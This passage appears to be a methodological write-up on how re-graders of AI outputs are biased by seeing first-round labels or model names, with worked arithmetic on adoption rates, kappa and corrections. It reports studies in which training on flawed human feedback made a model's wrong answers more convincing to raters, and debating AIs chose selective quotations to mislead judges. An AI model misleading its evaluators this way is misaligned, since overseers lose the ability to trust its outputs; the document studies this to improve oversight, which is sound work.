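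This is weak evidence that names make no difference, because much more than the names changed between the stages. In the first stage, the physicians questioned the systems, asking up to ten questions per case. The second stage used new cases, and a researcher asked the questions and put the answers into a common format. People may be more satisfied with an answer they worked to get, or more critical of one they watched develop, and either could mask an effect of the name. The comparison also pools the three systems, so if the names raised ratings for the medical system and lowered them for a general chatbot, the two effects could cancel out. Finally, the physicians rated how satisfied they were with the answers, not whether the answers were correct.

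The lack of a proper test matters because many evaluations show graders the model's name or do not report whether they hid it. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people graded models' answers to medical questions. Only 41 reported that the graders were blind to the source, 20 were unblinded, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

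No one has run the experiment yet, so the best evidence comes from similar cases. The experienced engineers at Microsoft were swayed by an author's rank but not by a disclosure of AI use, so a model's reputation probably has some influence on experts' ratings. However, the effect among the engineers was small and concerned general impressions of quality. We still don't know whether a model's name would make an expert miss a definite error.

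### Does hiding the name hide the source?

Some evaluations routinely hide the system's name. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, visitors see "Model A" and "Model B" and learn the real names only after they vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. But hiding the name doesn't conceal a system's identity from an expert who recognises its writing.

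*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people could not do so reliably, and in 6 they concluded that people could. Many of the participants were experts in the subject. Twenty oral surgeons correctly identified the authorship of research manuscripts 54% of the time, and 17 readers of medical school applications were right about 56% of personal statements. But two expert poets both picked out the AI's poem, and two raters of physiotherapy course applications spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

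The review may make experts look worse than they are. Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of people in it, not the number of judgements they made. By that method, 20 experts who were right 65% of the time would not count as better than chance, and the two physiotherapy raters do not either. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance, but most of the studies with experts were too small to pass this test. The accuracy figures themselves are more informative, and for the surgeons and the admissions readers they are close to 50%.

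People also do better when they know what to look for. In one of the reviewed studies, participants who had heard that they might be talking to a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Re-graders know from the start that they are reading AI outputs, so they may be more alert to a system's habits than the participants in many of these studies.

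Telling one AI system from another is a different task, and there is less research on it. Work by Chae and colleagues suggests that systems leave a recognisable trace. A simple classifier that saw only which story ingredients a model had picked named the right model out of ten 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Full answers contain further clues, such as layout, length and recurring phrases. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), nine physicians graded answers from five systems, and the researchers did not try to blind them because the systems all had "easily identifiable response structures".

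A classifier learns from many labelled examples of every system, an advantage most experts lack. A specialist is unlikely to recognise the style of a system they have never used, but might recognise one they use daily within a few lines. Researchers can remove some clues by putting all answers into a common format, as Ben Shitrit and colleagues did, but this also changes what the experts are grading.

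Experts who cannot identify the source may still have a belief about it. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read 62 discussions of difficult diagnoses, half by an AI system and half by doctors writing for a medical journal. They named the source correctly in only 16 cases (26%). Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the physicians were noticing a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They also rated the AI's discussions higher, so perhaps they assumed that the better discussions were by doctors. One physician credited an AI text with "human speech patterns" and called it "well reasoned".

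The same assumption complicates a finding in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, where licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who wrote it. Their guesses about the source were no better than chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed came from an expert. The belief may have raised the ratings, but clinicians may also have assumed that advice they liked came from an expert. Only an experiment that assigns the label, as the swapping studies do, can separate these two explanations.

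How much guessing the source distorts a comparison depends on how often the guesses are right. Suppose experts who know the source give system A's outputs 0.2 points more than they deserve and system B's outputs no bonus. Suppose that when the names are hidden, they guess between the two and add the same bonus to any output they think is A's. If they are right 75% of the time, 75% of A's outputs and 25% of B's get the bonus, so A's unfair lead shrinks from 0.2 points to 0.1. At 50% the lead disappears, although individual grades are still wrong. At 26%, the physicians' rate, B gets an unfair lead of about 0.1 points.

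## Is following the cue a mistake or a sensible use of information?

An expert who changes a verdict after seeing a colleague's may be learning from it. The colleague may have noticed a made-up quotation that the expert skimmed past, and even a "rejected" with no explanation is informative if the colleague is usually right. The expert should weigh the colleague's verdict according to how reliable each of them is. Whether a researcher should show the expert that verdict depends on what the second verdict is for.

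### When an expert should switch

*Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* (Wilson) discusses Adam Elga's version of a rule for disagreements of this kind. Before you think a question through, you estimate how likely you are to be right if an advisor disagrees with you. If the advisor does disagree, that estimate should become your confidence in your answer. An expert should therefore ask how often they are right when they disagree with the source of the cue. Elga (2006) argues that the rule also covers advisors who are more or less reliable than you.

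Suppose that right and wrong outputs are equally common, that an expert judges 85% of them correctly and a rater 75%, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the expert is right and the rater wrong is 0.85 × 0.25, or 0.2125. The chance of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.75, or 0.1125. The expert is therefore right in 0.2125 / (0.2125 + 0.1125), or about 65%, of disagreements. An expert who learns that the rater disagrees should become less confident but keep the same verdict.

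If the rater is right 90% of the time, the two products are 0.085 and 0.135, and the expert's own verdict is only 39% likely to be correct. An expert who wants to give the right answer should therefore switch. With these assumptions, switching makes sense whenever the rater is more reliable than the expert.

These percentages are averages, though, and an expert often knows more about a particular case. An expert who has run a program and watched it crash is far more than 85% likely to be right in calling it faulty, and should not defer to a rater who approved it. With only a vague suspicion, the same expert may be 60% likely to be right, and could reasonably defer even to the weaker rater. So when radiologists kept their firm alarms and dropped their tentative ones after seeing an AI's output, they may have been acting sensibly.

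The calculation also assumes that raters judge right and wrong outputs equally well, which isn't true under feedback exploitation because the model has learned to get wrong outputs approved. Suppose raters approve 95% of right outputs and 45% of wrong ones, which still makes them correct 75% of the time overall. An approval is then about twice as likely for a right output as for a wrong one (95 / 45), but a rejection is eleven times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one (55 / 5). The 85% expert who thinks an output is wrong and sees "approved" should still be 73% confident. If the same expert thinks an output is right and sees "rejected", their confidence should fall to 34%, and they should switch. These raters seldom reject right outputs, so a rejection probably means they found a real fault.

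In a study of feedback exploitation, this makes it hard to defend an expert who drops an objection to an approved output. It also suggests that much of the benefit of showing labels would come from the rejections, especially if the rater gave a written reason. An expert can check a reason against the output, so the new verdict doesn't depend on the rater's reliability.

### A better verdict can be worse evidence

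The objection to showing labels is that a re-grade is meant to measure how often the first raters were wrong, so it needs reference grades that don't repeat their mistakes.

In medical research, a test's result can influence the reference standard used to judge that test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two ways this can happen. In diagnostic review bias, doctors who know that a test was positive search the reference images harder for disease. In incorporation bias, the test's result forms part of the reference itself, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Both biases can arise when a re-grader sees the first-round label.

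*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) contains an extreme case of incorporation. Annotators looking for errors in sections of medical text were perfect by definition when measured against the labels they had agreed on, but they had caught only 20 or 21% of the sections with errors when measured against references that added further adjudication. A similar problem arises when people create a reference by correcting a program's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) showed that grammatical labels made this way, which researchers commonly treat as a gold standard, drift towards the program's own labels.

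Forensic scientists call the conflict between an expert's accuracy and independence the criminalist's paradox. The main example in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) is a fingerprint expert who knows the result of a DNA test on the same print. DNA analysis is more reliable, so an expert who takes the result into account will probably be right more often. But the court hears from both experts, and if the DNA result has already shaped the fingerprint verdict, the court counts it twice. Jeff Kukucka, quoted in the paper, says that an untrained person could achieve respectable accuracy by repeating the DNA result, and that it would be absurd to give that person's opinion any independent value.

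The same double counting occurs in the re-grade. If the rater who is right 90% of the time and the expert who is right 85% of the time independently approve an output, it is 98% likely to be right. An expert who sees the label and follows the rule above will always copy this rater, which raises the expert's accuracy from 85% to 90%. But an output approved by both is then only 90% likely to be right, because the second approval adds no information. A researcher who treats the two approvals as independent will still put the figure at 98%. The overturn rate will be zero, whereas a blinded expert would have disagreed with 22% of the labels.

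A researcher who hides the label from the expert can still use it. The researcher then has two independent verdicts, and can trust the 78% of outputs on which they agree and send the other 22% to arbitration. Sikorski and Gebharter similarly argue that the fingerprint expert should ignore the DNA result, but the judge should consider everything. Blinding does prevent the expert from checking the rater's reasons, unless the expert sees them after recording a verdict.

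Adding more experts does not help if each can see the earlier verdicts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory of what happens when people choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. In the simplest model, everyone is equally reliable, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two people make the same choice, the third should copy them even when their own evidence points the other way. The third choice then adds no information, so everyone after that is in the same position. If each person's own evidence is right 75% of the time, the formula implies that about 19% of such chains settle on the wrong answer, however long they get. The majority of a large independent panel would almost never be wrong. Everyone in the chain is behaving rationally, so asking experts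 to be sensible about labels is not enough to prevent these errors.

There is less direct evidence that the paradox does harm in practice. Sikorski and Gebharter acknowledge that nobody has tested how such influence on forensic experts affects the correctness of court verdicts, though a simulation supports the concern. Some forensic experts still favour using the extra information. In medicine, *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that the skin-biopsy trial's researchers recommend hiding first opinions if the goal is an independent diagnosis, although most of the doctors preferred to see them.

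### When the same output fools both judges

Blinding prevents an expert from copying a rater's mistake, but a persuasive output can still lead both to make the same mistake independently. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges answered questions about a story after hearing from AI systems that quoted it. In sessions where a single AI argued for one answer, judges chose wrongly 22% of the time. When the AI argued for a wrong answer, it often picked quotations that seemed to support that answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Two judges who rely on the same selective quotations are likely to make the same mistake.

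In a variation of the earlier example, the expert is still right 85% of the time and the rater 75%, but both misjudge the same one output in ten. Their other mistakes remain independent.

| | Independent mistakes | One output in ten fools both |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right when they agree | 94% | 87% |
| Expert is right when they disagree | 65% | 77% |

Agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct, because some of it comes from the shared mistakes. The second row changes because an output that fools both judges never causes a disagreement. The disagreements that remain come mostly from the rater's additional mistakes, so the expert has even less reason to defer to the rater. For the researcher, shared mistakes mean that a blinded re-grade will still miss some wrongly approved outputs. More time and access to the full source should reduce the number it misses, since an expert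 who can read the whole story can find the quotations the AI left out.

### Experts who judged first and then saw the answer

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) recorded experts' blind choices and then showed them the official answer, so we can see how often they switched to it. The study tests whether AI models can recognise flaws in machine-learning experiments. The researchers took experiment designs from published papers and had a model insert a flaw into a copy of each, such as tuning a method on the data meant for its final test. In the answer key for the resulting 1,858 pairs, the original is always the sounder design.

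An inserted flaw may be harmless, so the researchers had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs, one person per pair. The validator saw the two designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or "unclear". The validator then learned which design was the original and what the intended flaw was, and rated the pair "valid", "ambiguous" or "invalid". "Valid" meant that the flaw was real and the original was clearly better.

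| Blind choice | Pairs | Judged valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 123 | 114 (93%) | 9 | 0 |
| Tampered copy | 73 | 46 (63%) | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) | 4 | 4 |

In 46 cases, a validator preferred the tampered copy but agreed after the reveal that the original was clearly better. Validators judged 166 of the 210 pairs (79%) valid. Ebadian and colleagues adjust this to 86% because they had deliberately included many difficult pairs. If the 46 reversals were not counted as valid, the unadjusted figure would be 57%.

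Validators could easily have reversed their verdicts because they learned something. The typical edit changed only 2% of a design about a thousand words long, and a validator could see the highlighted change without realising why it mattered until the description explained it. Validators also didn't accept everything they were told. In 27 of the 73 cases where they had chosen the tampered copy, they called the pair ambiguous or invalid, often because they considered the change a legitimate alternative.

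They could also be anchoring. In the practice item, which had the same layout as the real ones, a wrong choice brought up a cross, the words "Not quite" and the name of the better design. The validator then read an argument for the official answer and none against it, as did the people in the earlier chatbot study who saw GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them.

Other details of the results do not settle the question. If validators were deferring to the key, those who had answered "unclear" should have been the easiest to persuade, yet they accepted it least often. But there were only 14 such cases, and neither design may have been better in those pairs. Validators' first choices may also have influenced them. None of the 123 who had picked the original called the pair invalid, compared with 13 of the 73 who had picked the copy. People who had just learned that they were right may not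 have examined the flaw closely, but some of those 13 may have picked the copy because they could see that the change was harmless.

Applying Bayes' rule doesn't show which explanation is correct either. Among validators who made a definite choice, 63% picked the original. If the key is right 86% of the time and mistakes are independent, then validators are right about 68% of the time. A validator who disagrees with the key is then right only about one time in four, and should usually switch. But the 86% comes from the validators' verdicts after the reveal, so it may already reflect their deference and can't safely be used to justify it.

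An earlier study, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), has the same ambiguity. Eighteen American primary care doctors checked the medical exam questions in MedQA, a widely used test of medical AI. They answered each question, then saw the official answer and could change their own. The average overlap between doctors' answers rose from about 50% to about 75% after they saw it. The official answer may have reminded them of a fact they had forgotten, or they may have assumed it was right. By unanimous vote, the doctors found likely errors in the answer key for 2.9% of questions. The researchers counted an error only when doctors still rejected the official answer after seeing it, so any deference to the key would have hidden further errors.

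Never showing experts the answer key also has a drawback. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians evaluated GPT-4's answers to 319 MedQA questions without seeing the official answers. When both clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the question was too hard, the key was wrong, or the clinicians were following British practice on an American exam. Showing the clinicians the key afterwards might have resolved some of these cases. A staged reveal allows this and preserves the blind verdicts for measuring the first raters' errors.

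### Showing a false answer

*Tampered ML* could have separated learning from anchoring by revealing a false key for some pairs. The screen would name the tampered copy as the original and describe a plausible but nonexistent flaw in the other design. Validators learning from the descriptions should reverse their choice often when the key is true and rarely when it is false, while those deferring to the key would reverse about equally often in both cases. If 63% reversed after a true key and 50% after a false one, most of the agreement would be worthless as a check on the benchmark. The skin-biopsy trial used a different control, showing a colleague's contrary diagnosis with a random selection of slides and none with the rest.

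Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on AI graders in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five models marked answers to 1,151 physics questions, first without a solution, then with the correct one, then with one that contained a deliberate error such as a reversed sign. The average of the models' marks differed from the human marks by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 31.6% with the false one. The improvement with the correct solution could have come from checking the physics or from matching answers to the key, but the larger error with the false solution showed that the models relied heavily on matching.

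The models still used some judgement, because even with false solutions they ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the human markers did (a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 without a solution). The instructions also told them to compare each answer with the supplied solution and be strict, so some of what looks like anchoring was the models following instructions. Validators in *Tampered ML* had more freedom, because their task was to question the key. They might therefore resist a false key better than the models did, but the 210 pairs included no false keys, so the 46 reversals cannot show whether they would.

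## How far can anchoring distort a measured rate of exploited feedback?

How much more reliable the first raters look when re-graders can see their labels depends mainly on the adoption rate:

*a* = 1 − (overturn rate with the label shown ÷ overturn rate with the label hidden)

If *a* is 0, the label has no net effect. If it is 1, experts agree with every label they see. A negative *a* means that seeing labels makes experts object more often.

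### The adoption rate in English mammography

The disagreement rates that Cooper and colleagues found among English second readers give an adoption rate of 1 − 33.01 / 38.61, or 0.145, after a recall. After a "normal" verdict, disagreement was almost the same with and without blinding, so *a* is about zero. If all readings are independent, the margin of error from chance alone is about ±0.02 for the first figure and ±0.03 for the second.

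Researchers should calculate the adoption rate, *a*, separately for each kind of verdict. Across all the English mammograms, readers disagreed in 3.57% of cases when the second reader was blinded and 3.37% when not blinded, which gives an adoption rate of 0.056. That figure averages a clear effect on recalls with no effect on passes. It is also too low because first readers recalled more women at the unblinded centres, and second readers dispute recalls far more often than passes.

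Confounding is a bigger problem than chance. The formula assumes that readers at the unblinded centres would have rejected 38.61% of recalls if they had worked blind. If they would have rejected only 36%, perhaps because they were more willing to recall women themselves, the true adoption rate is 0.08. If they would have rejected 41%, perhaps because their first readers' extra recalls were weak, the rate is 0.19. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age and for differences between readers and centres, implies a rate of 0.16 for women at their first screen. The adjustment changes the estimate little, but it cannot account for unrecorded differences.

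The English figure may also be too low for less experienced re-graders. Cooper and colleagues excluded trainees, and second readers performed better than first readers, which suggests that senior staff often read second.

### What adoption does to the false positive rate

Suppose 80 of 200 outputs are wrong. The first raters approve 40 of the wrong outputs and 100 of the 120 right ones, so their actual false positive rate is 50%. Experts who never make a mistake and cannot see the raters' labels would overturn 60 of those labels, 40 approvals and 20 rejections.

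If the experts see the labels and *a* is 0.25 for both kinds, they let 10 of the 40 mistaken approvals stand and overturn 30. They also let 5 of the 20 mistaken rejections stand, so they call 5 right outputs wrong. In total they judge 75 outputs wrong: the 30 overturned approvals, the 40 correct rejections and the 5 mistaken rejections they let stand. The raters approved 30 of these 75, so the measured false positive rate is 40%.

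If the experts adopt only approvals, they judge 70 outputs wrong, of which the raters approved 30, and the measured rate is 43%. If they adopt only rejections, the rate is 40 out of 85, or 47%, so most of the distortion comes from approvals. The English second readers followed only "recall", the verdict that something was wrong, which is closer to "rejected" than to "approved". Re-graders who behaved like them would lower the measured rate only from 50% to 48%. But the Dutch readers apparently followed "normal" verdicts too, so a researcher can't count on the milder pattern.

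The next table uses the same 200 outputs and varies the adoption rate. The rate in the top row is close to the English figure for recalls, and the rate in the bottom row matches the rough estimate for firearms examiners.

| Adoption rate | Measured rate, approvals adopted | Measured rate, both labels adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 46% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 23% | 18% |

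When experts adopt only approvals, a false positive rate with a true value of *f* is measured as (1 − *a*) × *f* / (1 − *a* × *f*). The proportional reduction is greatest when the true rate is low. With *a* at 0.25, a true rate of 10% is measured as 7.7%, almost a quarter lower, while a true rate of 90% is measured as 87%.

Experts also make their own mistakes, which can hide the effect of the label. Suppose that blinded experts wrongly reject 8 of the 100 right outputs that the raters approved. They then measure a rate of 48 out of 88, or 55%, when the correct rate is 50%. With the labels visible and *a* at 0.25 for both kinds, they measure 44%. At an adoption rate of about 0.12, the two errors would cancel and the experts would measure 50%.

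### Why agreement looks better than it is

Researchers often report how well re-graders agree with the first raters, usually as Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, if each kept their overall approval rate but handed out verdicts at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each approve half of 200 outputs and disagree on 60, they agree on 70%. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40. If the second judge sees the first one's labels and *a* is 0.25, 45 disagreements remain and agreement rises to 77.5%. As long as equal numbers of disagreements disappear in each direction, both judges still approve half the outputs, so chance agreement stays at 50% and kappa rises to 0.275 / 0.50, or 0.55.

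Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. Adoption multiplies the observed disagreement by 1 − *a* and does not change the chance disagreement, so in general the new kappa is 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − kappa), or *a* + (1 − *a*) × kappa. Even experts whose blind verdicts agreed with the raters' no better than chance would reach a kappa of *a*.

The rule is only approximate when adoption changes how many outputs the experts approve. In the main example, they approve 125 outputs instead of 120, and kappa rises from 0.35 to 0.50, slightly less than the 0.51 the rule predicts. The bias therefore makes the re-grade look more trustworthy while lowering the measured false positive rate from 50% to 40%.

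### Comparing a model before and after training

In studies of feedback exploitation, whether training raised the rate often matters more than the rate itself. Suppose the example above describes a model before training. After training, the model still gets 80 of 200 outputs wrong, but raters now approve 56 of those 80, so the true false positive rate has risen from 50% to 70%. Raters still approve 100 of the 120 right outputs, and the experts adopt both kinds of label.

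| | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Measured, *a* = 0.25 for both models | 40% | 59% | 19 points |
| Measured, *a* = 0.25 before and 0.50 after | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

If experts adopt labels equally often for both models, both measured rates are too low, but the rise is almost unchanged. If they adopt labels more often for the trained model, most of the rise disappears. At an adoption rate of 0.58 for that model, the rise would vanish.

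Unequal adoption is plausible because training can make wrong answers more persuasive. An expert who has caught a made-up quotation has a firm reason to object, but a polished wrong answer may leave only a vague doubt. If re-graders mostly drop their tentative objections, as the Swedish radiologists did with their alarms, the label will hide the most errors for the model that is best at misleading people. But nobody seems to have measured adoption rates for the same model before and after training, so the 0.50 in the table is only an illustration.

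*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes the same danger in simulations that compare two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The reference strongly distorted the measured difference in accuracy only when its errors were strongly correlated with one test's errors and uncorrelated with the other's. Re-graders who adopt the raters' labels create such a correlation because they repeat the raters' mistakes. Odds ratios were more biased than differences in percentage points, even when the errors were uncorrelated, so it is probably better to report the difference in percentage points.

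### When experts know which system they are grading

Even when the label is hidden, experts' bias can inflate the result if they know which outputs came from the trained model and expect it to mislead people. Suppose training had no effect, so both models have a true false positive rate of 50%. The experts judge the earlier model's outputs accurately but wrongly reject 12 of the trained model's 120 correct outputs, 10 of which raters had approved. The experts now count 92 wrong outputs, 50 of them approved, and report a rate of 54%, so training appears to have raised the rate by 4 points.

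The best evidence on the size of this kind of bias comes from clinical trials, where the person judging whether a patient has recovered may know which treatment the patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, usually in the same patients. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

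The comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors used the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the control. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the new treatments looked better than they should have. For example, if blinded assessors counted 50 failures among 100 control patients and 30 among 100 treated patients, a bias of that size would lead unblinded assessors to count about 22 failures among the treated patients, assuming they still counted 50 among the controls.

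Unblinded assessors were more lenient in both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. Yet the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A few verdicts biased in the same direction can substantially change a comparison, so high agreement between blinded and unblinded re-graders would not show that knowing the system's name does not bias the results.

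If suspicious re-graders exaggerated the effect of training by the same ratio, a true rise from 50% to 70% would look like a rise from 50% to 78%. That is a guess at the scale, since no study has measured the ratio for AI outputs. In individual trials, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues think the bias probably ran the other way in one trial, which compared an oral drug with an intravenous version of the same substance.

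Studies that compare different trials often find no such bias. Moustgaard (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses and found no evidence that a lack of blinding changed the estimated effects on average. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) for unblinded assessors, with objective and subjective outcomes pooled. Objective outcomes such as death leave little room for an assessor's bias, so pooling could hide an effect on subjective ones. But *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no effect of unblinded assessors on either kind of outcome, with a ratio of 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) for subjective harms. The same study found an effect when participants were unblinded, so its method could detect one.

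Comparisons within a trial are better evidence of whether knowing the treatment can sway an assessor, because the treatment and nearly all the patients stay the same. Trials with blinded assessors may differ from other trials in many ways that offset or mimic bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of evidence, rates the certainty as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between them. However, the 21 trials were an unusual group, and 15 of them tested surgery or another procedure. The negative results on harms suggest that assessors are not biased about everything they judge. An expert with no stake in whether training made a model misleading may be more like the assessors in the studies of harms than like a surgeon who hopes an operation worked.

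### How large the bias is in studies of medical tests

Studies of medical tests resemble a re-grade more closely, because knowing a test's result can bias the reading of the standard it is checked against. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of an ultrasound test that was checked against venography, an X-ray of the veins. The researchers did not say whether the doctors who read the X-rays had seen the ultrasound results, so readers cannot tell how much of the reported accuracy was real.

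The size of this bias is poorly known. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Rutjes, 2004) found limited evidence on the effect of reading one test with knowledge of the other, and none on the effect of including a test's result in its own reference standard. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) concluded that design flaws can affect estimates of accuracy, by amounts that may vary between situations, and that incomplete reporting makes these flaws hard to study. Researchers therefore have no standard discount to apply to an unblinded re-grade.

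### Correcting the figures afterwards

A researcher who knows the adoption rate can undo its effect arithmetically. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, developed such a correction for image labelling, where annotators see a proposed label and either accept it or choose another. They noticed that acceptance rose almost in a straight line with the share of people who chose the same label unprompted. If *P* is that share and *A* is the share who accept the proposal, then

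*A* = δ + (1* − δ) × *P*

Here δ (delta) is the share of people who would accept a proposal that nobody would choose unprompted, and 1* is the highest possible acceptance, which is close to 1. If 1* is exactly 1, the share who reject the proposal falls from 1 − *P* to (1 − δ) × (1 − *P*), so δ is the adoption rate under another name. Solving for *P* gives the correction:

*P* = (*A* − δ) / (1* − δ)

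In the 200-output example, experts who see the labels accept 110 of the 140 approvals, or 78.6%. With δ at 0.25 and 1* at 1, the formula gives 71.4%, or 100 of 140, which recovers the full count of 40 overturned approvals. Applying the same correction to rejections recovers the full count of 20 overturned rejections, and the false positive rate returns to 50%. The correction restores the totals but cannot identify the 10 wrong outputs that the experts accepted. It is also sensitive to δ. Assuming 0.10 would give a false positive rate of 43%, and assuming 0.40 would give 59%.

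Using a δ measured on another task is risky, because Schmarje and colleagues found values from 0.10 to 0.58 across four image collections. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the bias separately for each of their collections. They had 11 annotators label about 1,000 objects per collection without a proposed label, then compared these labels with those from people who had seen a proposal for the same objects. For kitchen objects, an average of 73% of labels matched the proposal when annotators had not seen it and 90% when they had, an adoption rate of 0.63. They found no bias towards the proposal in KITTI, a collection of street scenes.

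Part of the measured difference may have a cause other than anchoring. The annotators who saw no proposal also worked through a shuffled mix of objects, to keep them from falling into a rhythm, and they took about twice as long. They may have judged more carefully for that reason alone.

Much of the bias remained even with settings tuned to each collection. Penquitt and colleagues tried hundreds of settings and kept those that brought the labels closest to the unprompted ones. For Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the formula above reduced the excess share of the proposed label only from 6.1 to 5.5 percentage points. For kitchen objects, a simpler method did better. It multiplies the proposed label's share by a fixed factor, here 0.3, and rescales all the shares to add up to 1, so a share of 90% becomes 73% but a unanimous label stays unanimous. This cut the excess from 16.8 points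 to 7.2. These figures include the objects used for tuning, so the correction might do slightly worse on new ones.

The formula makes assumptions that could easily fail in a re-grade of AI outputs. Its straight line implies that experts drop firm and tentative objections at the same rate, but the Swedish radiologists did not. Estimating *A* for a single item also takes many votes, and most outputs in a re-grade get one or two, so a researcher can correct only the totals. The formula assumes that people who reject a proposal then choose as they would have unprompted, which fails if a visible label makes some experts answer "can't tell" instead of objecting. It also uses one δ for a whole collection. If experts adopt labels more readily for a more persuasive model, a single δ would leave the comparison between the two models biased, so the researcher needs a sample of blind verdicts on each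 model's outputs.

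## What have studies of exploited feedback hidden from their graders?

Hiding a cue from re-graders is safer than correcting for it afterwards. Published studies differ in what they hid, partly because their graders had different jobs. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters gave first verdicts, which the researchers compared with answer keys. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo checked crowdworkers' verdicts by marking 300 outputs themselves. For the *Research Update* of August 2025, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed AI-written code that automatic tests had already graded. In March 2026, METR gave a similar job to outside programmers.

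Two other projects blinded expert graders, though they measured how well AI systems do professional work rather than whether the systems exploit feedback. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work by AI systems and by people. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), software engineers checked the verdicts of AI graders.

| Graders | Source of the output | First-round label | Model confidence | Hypothesis | Earlier exposure to the item |
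|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: raters | Hidden (before or after training) | None existed | In the wording only | Unclear | Each question seen once |
| Hosking and colleagues: crowdworkers | Style instructions hidden | None existed | In the wording, varied on purpose | Only some knew which errors to look for | Different people for each type of rating |
| Hosking and colleagues: the authors | Unclear | Unclear | In the wording, varied on purpose | Known | Had designed the style instructions |
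| METR, 2025: researchers | Known | Test results known | No figure mentioned | Known | Had read the tasks and the human solutions |
| METR, 2026: maintainers | Hidden, but could be guessed | "Passed" visible | No figure mentioned | Knew that some patches were human | Same task seen several times |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: professionals | Names removed, style left | None existed | In the wording only | Unclear | Unclear |
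| Heiner and colleagues: engineers | Unclear | Colleague's hidden, AI graders' visible if unanimous | Implied by unanimity | Unclear | Unclear |

### Answer keys instead of re-graders

Wen and colleagues assigned questions to raters at random and never gave anyone the same question twice. The models from before and after training answered the same questions, so a rater who had already worked out the answer while judging one model would have caught the other model's mistake more easily.

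Raters approved a larger share of wrong outputs after the model was trained. This false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on reading questions when the reward model had learned from ratings of that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from general chatbot preferences. On programming problems it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The researchers calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from the trained model failing on trickier questions.

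The studies used answer keys and programming tests instead of re-graders, so there was no re-grader to anchor. The keys and tests existed before the models wrote anything, so their makers could not have seen a model's argument or a rater's approval. When outputs have no answer key, a re-grade can only approximate this independence by hiding such cues from the re-graders.

The raters could still have noticed that the outputs came in two styles, because the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure. But the raters did not know which style belonged to the trained model, and they did not put less effort into judging its outputs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on its programs and 540 on the earlier model's, and they used the full three minutes on reading questions for both models.

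Screening probably made the false positive rates lower than they would be among ordinary raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially any who agreed blindly with the model. They also paid twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

A further experiment rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead of for scoring well with an imitation of human raters. The false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

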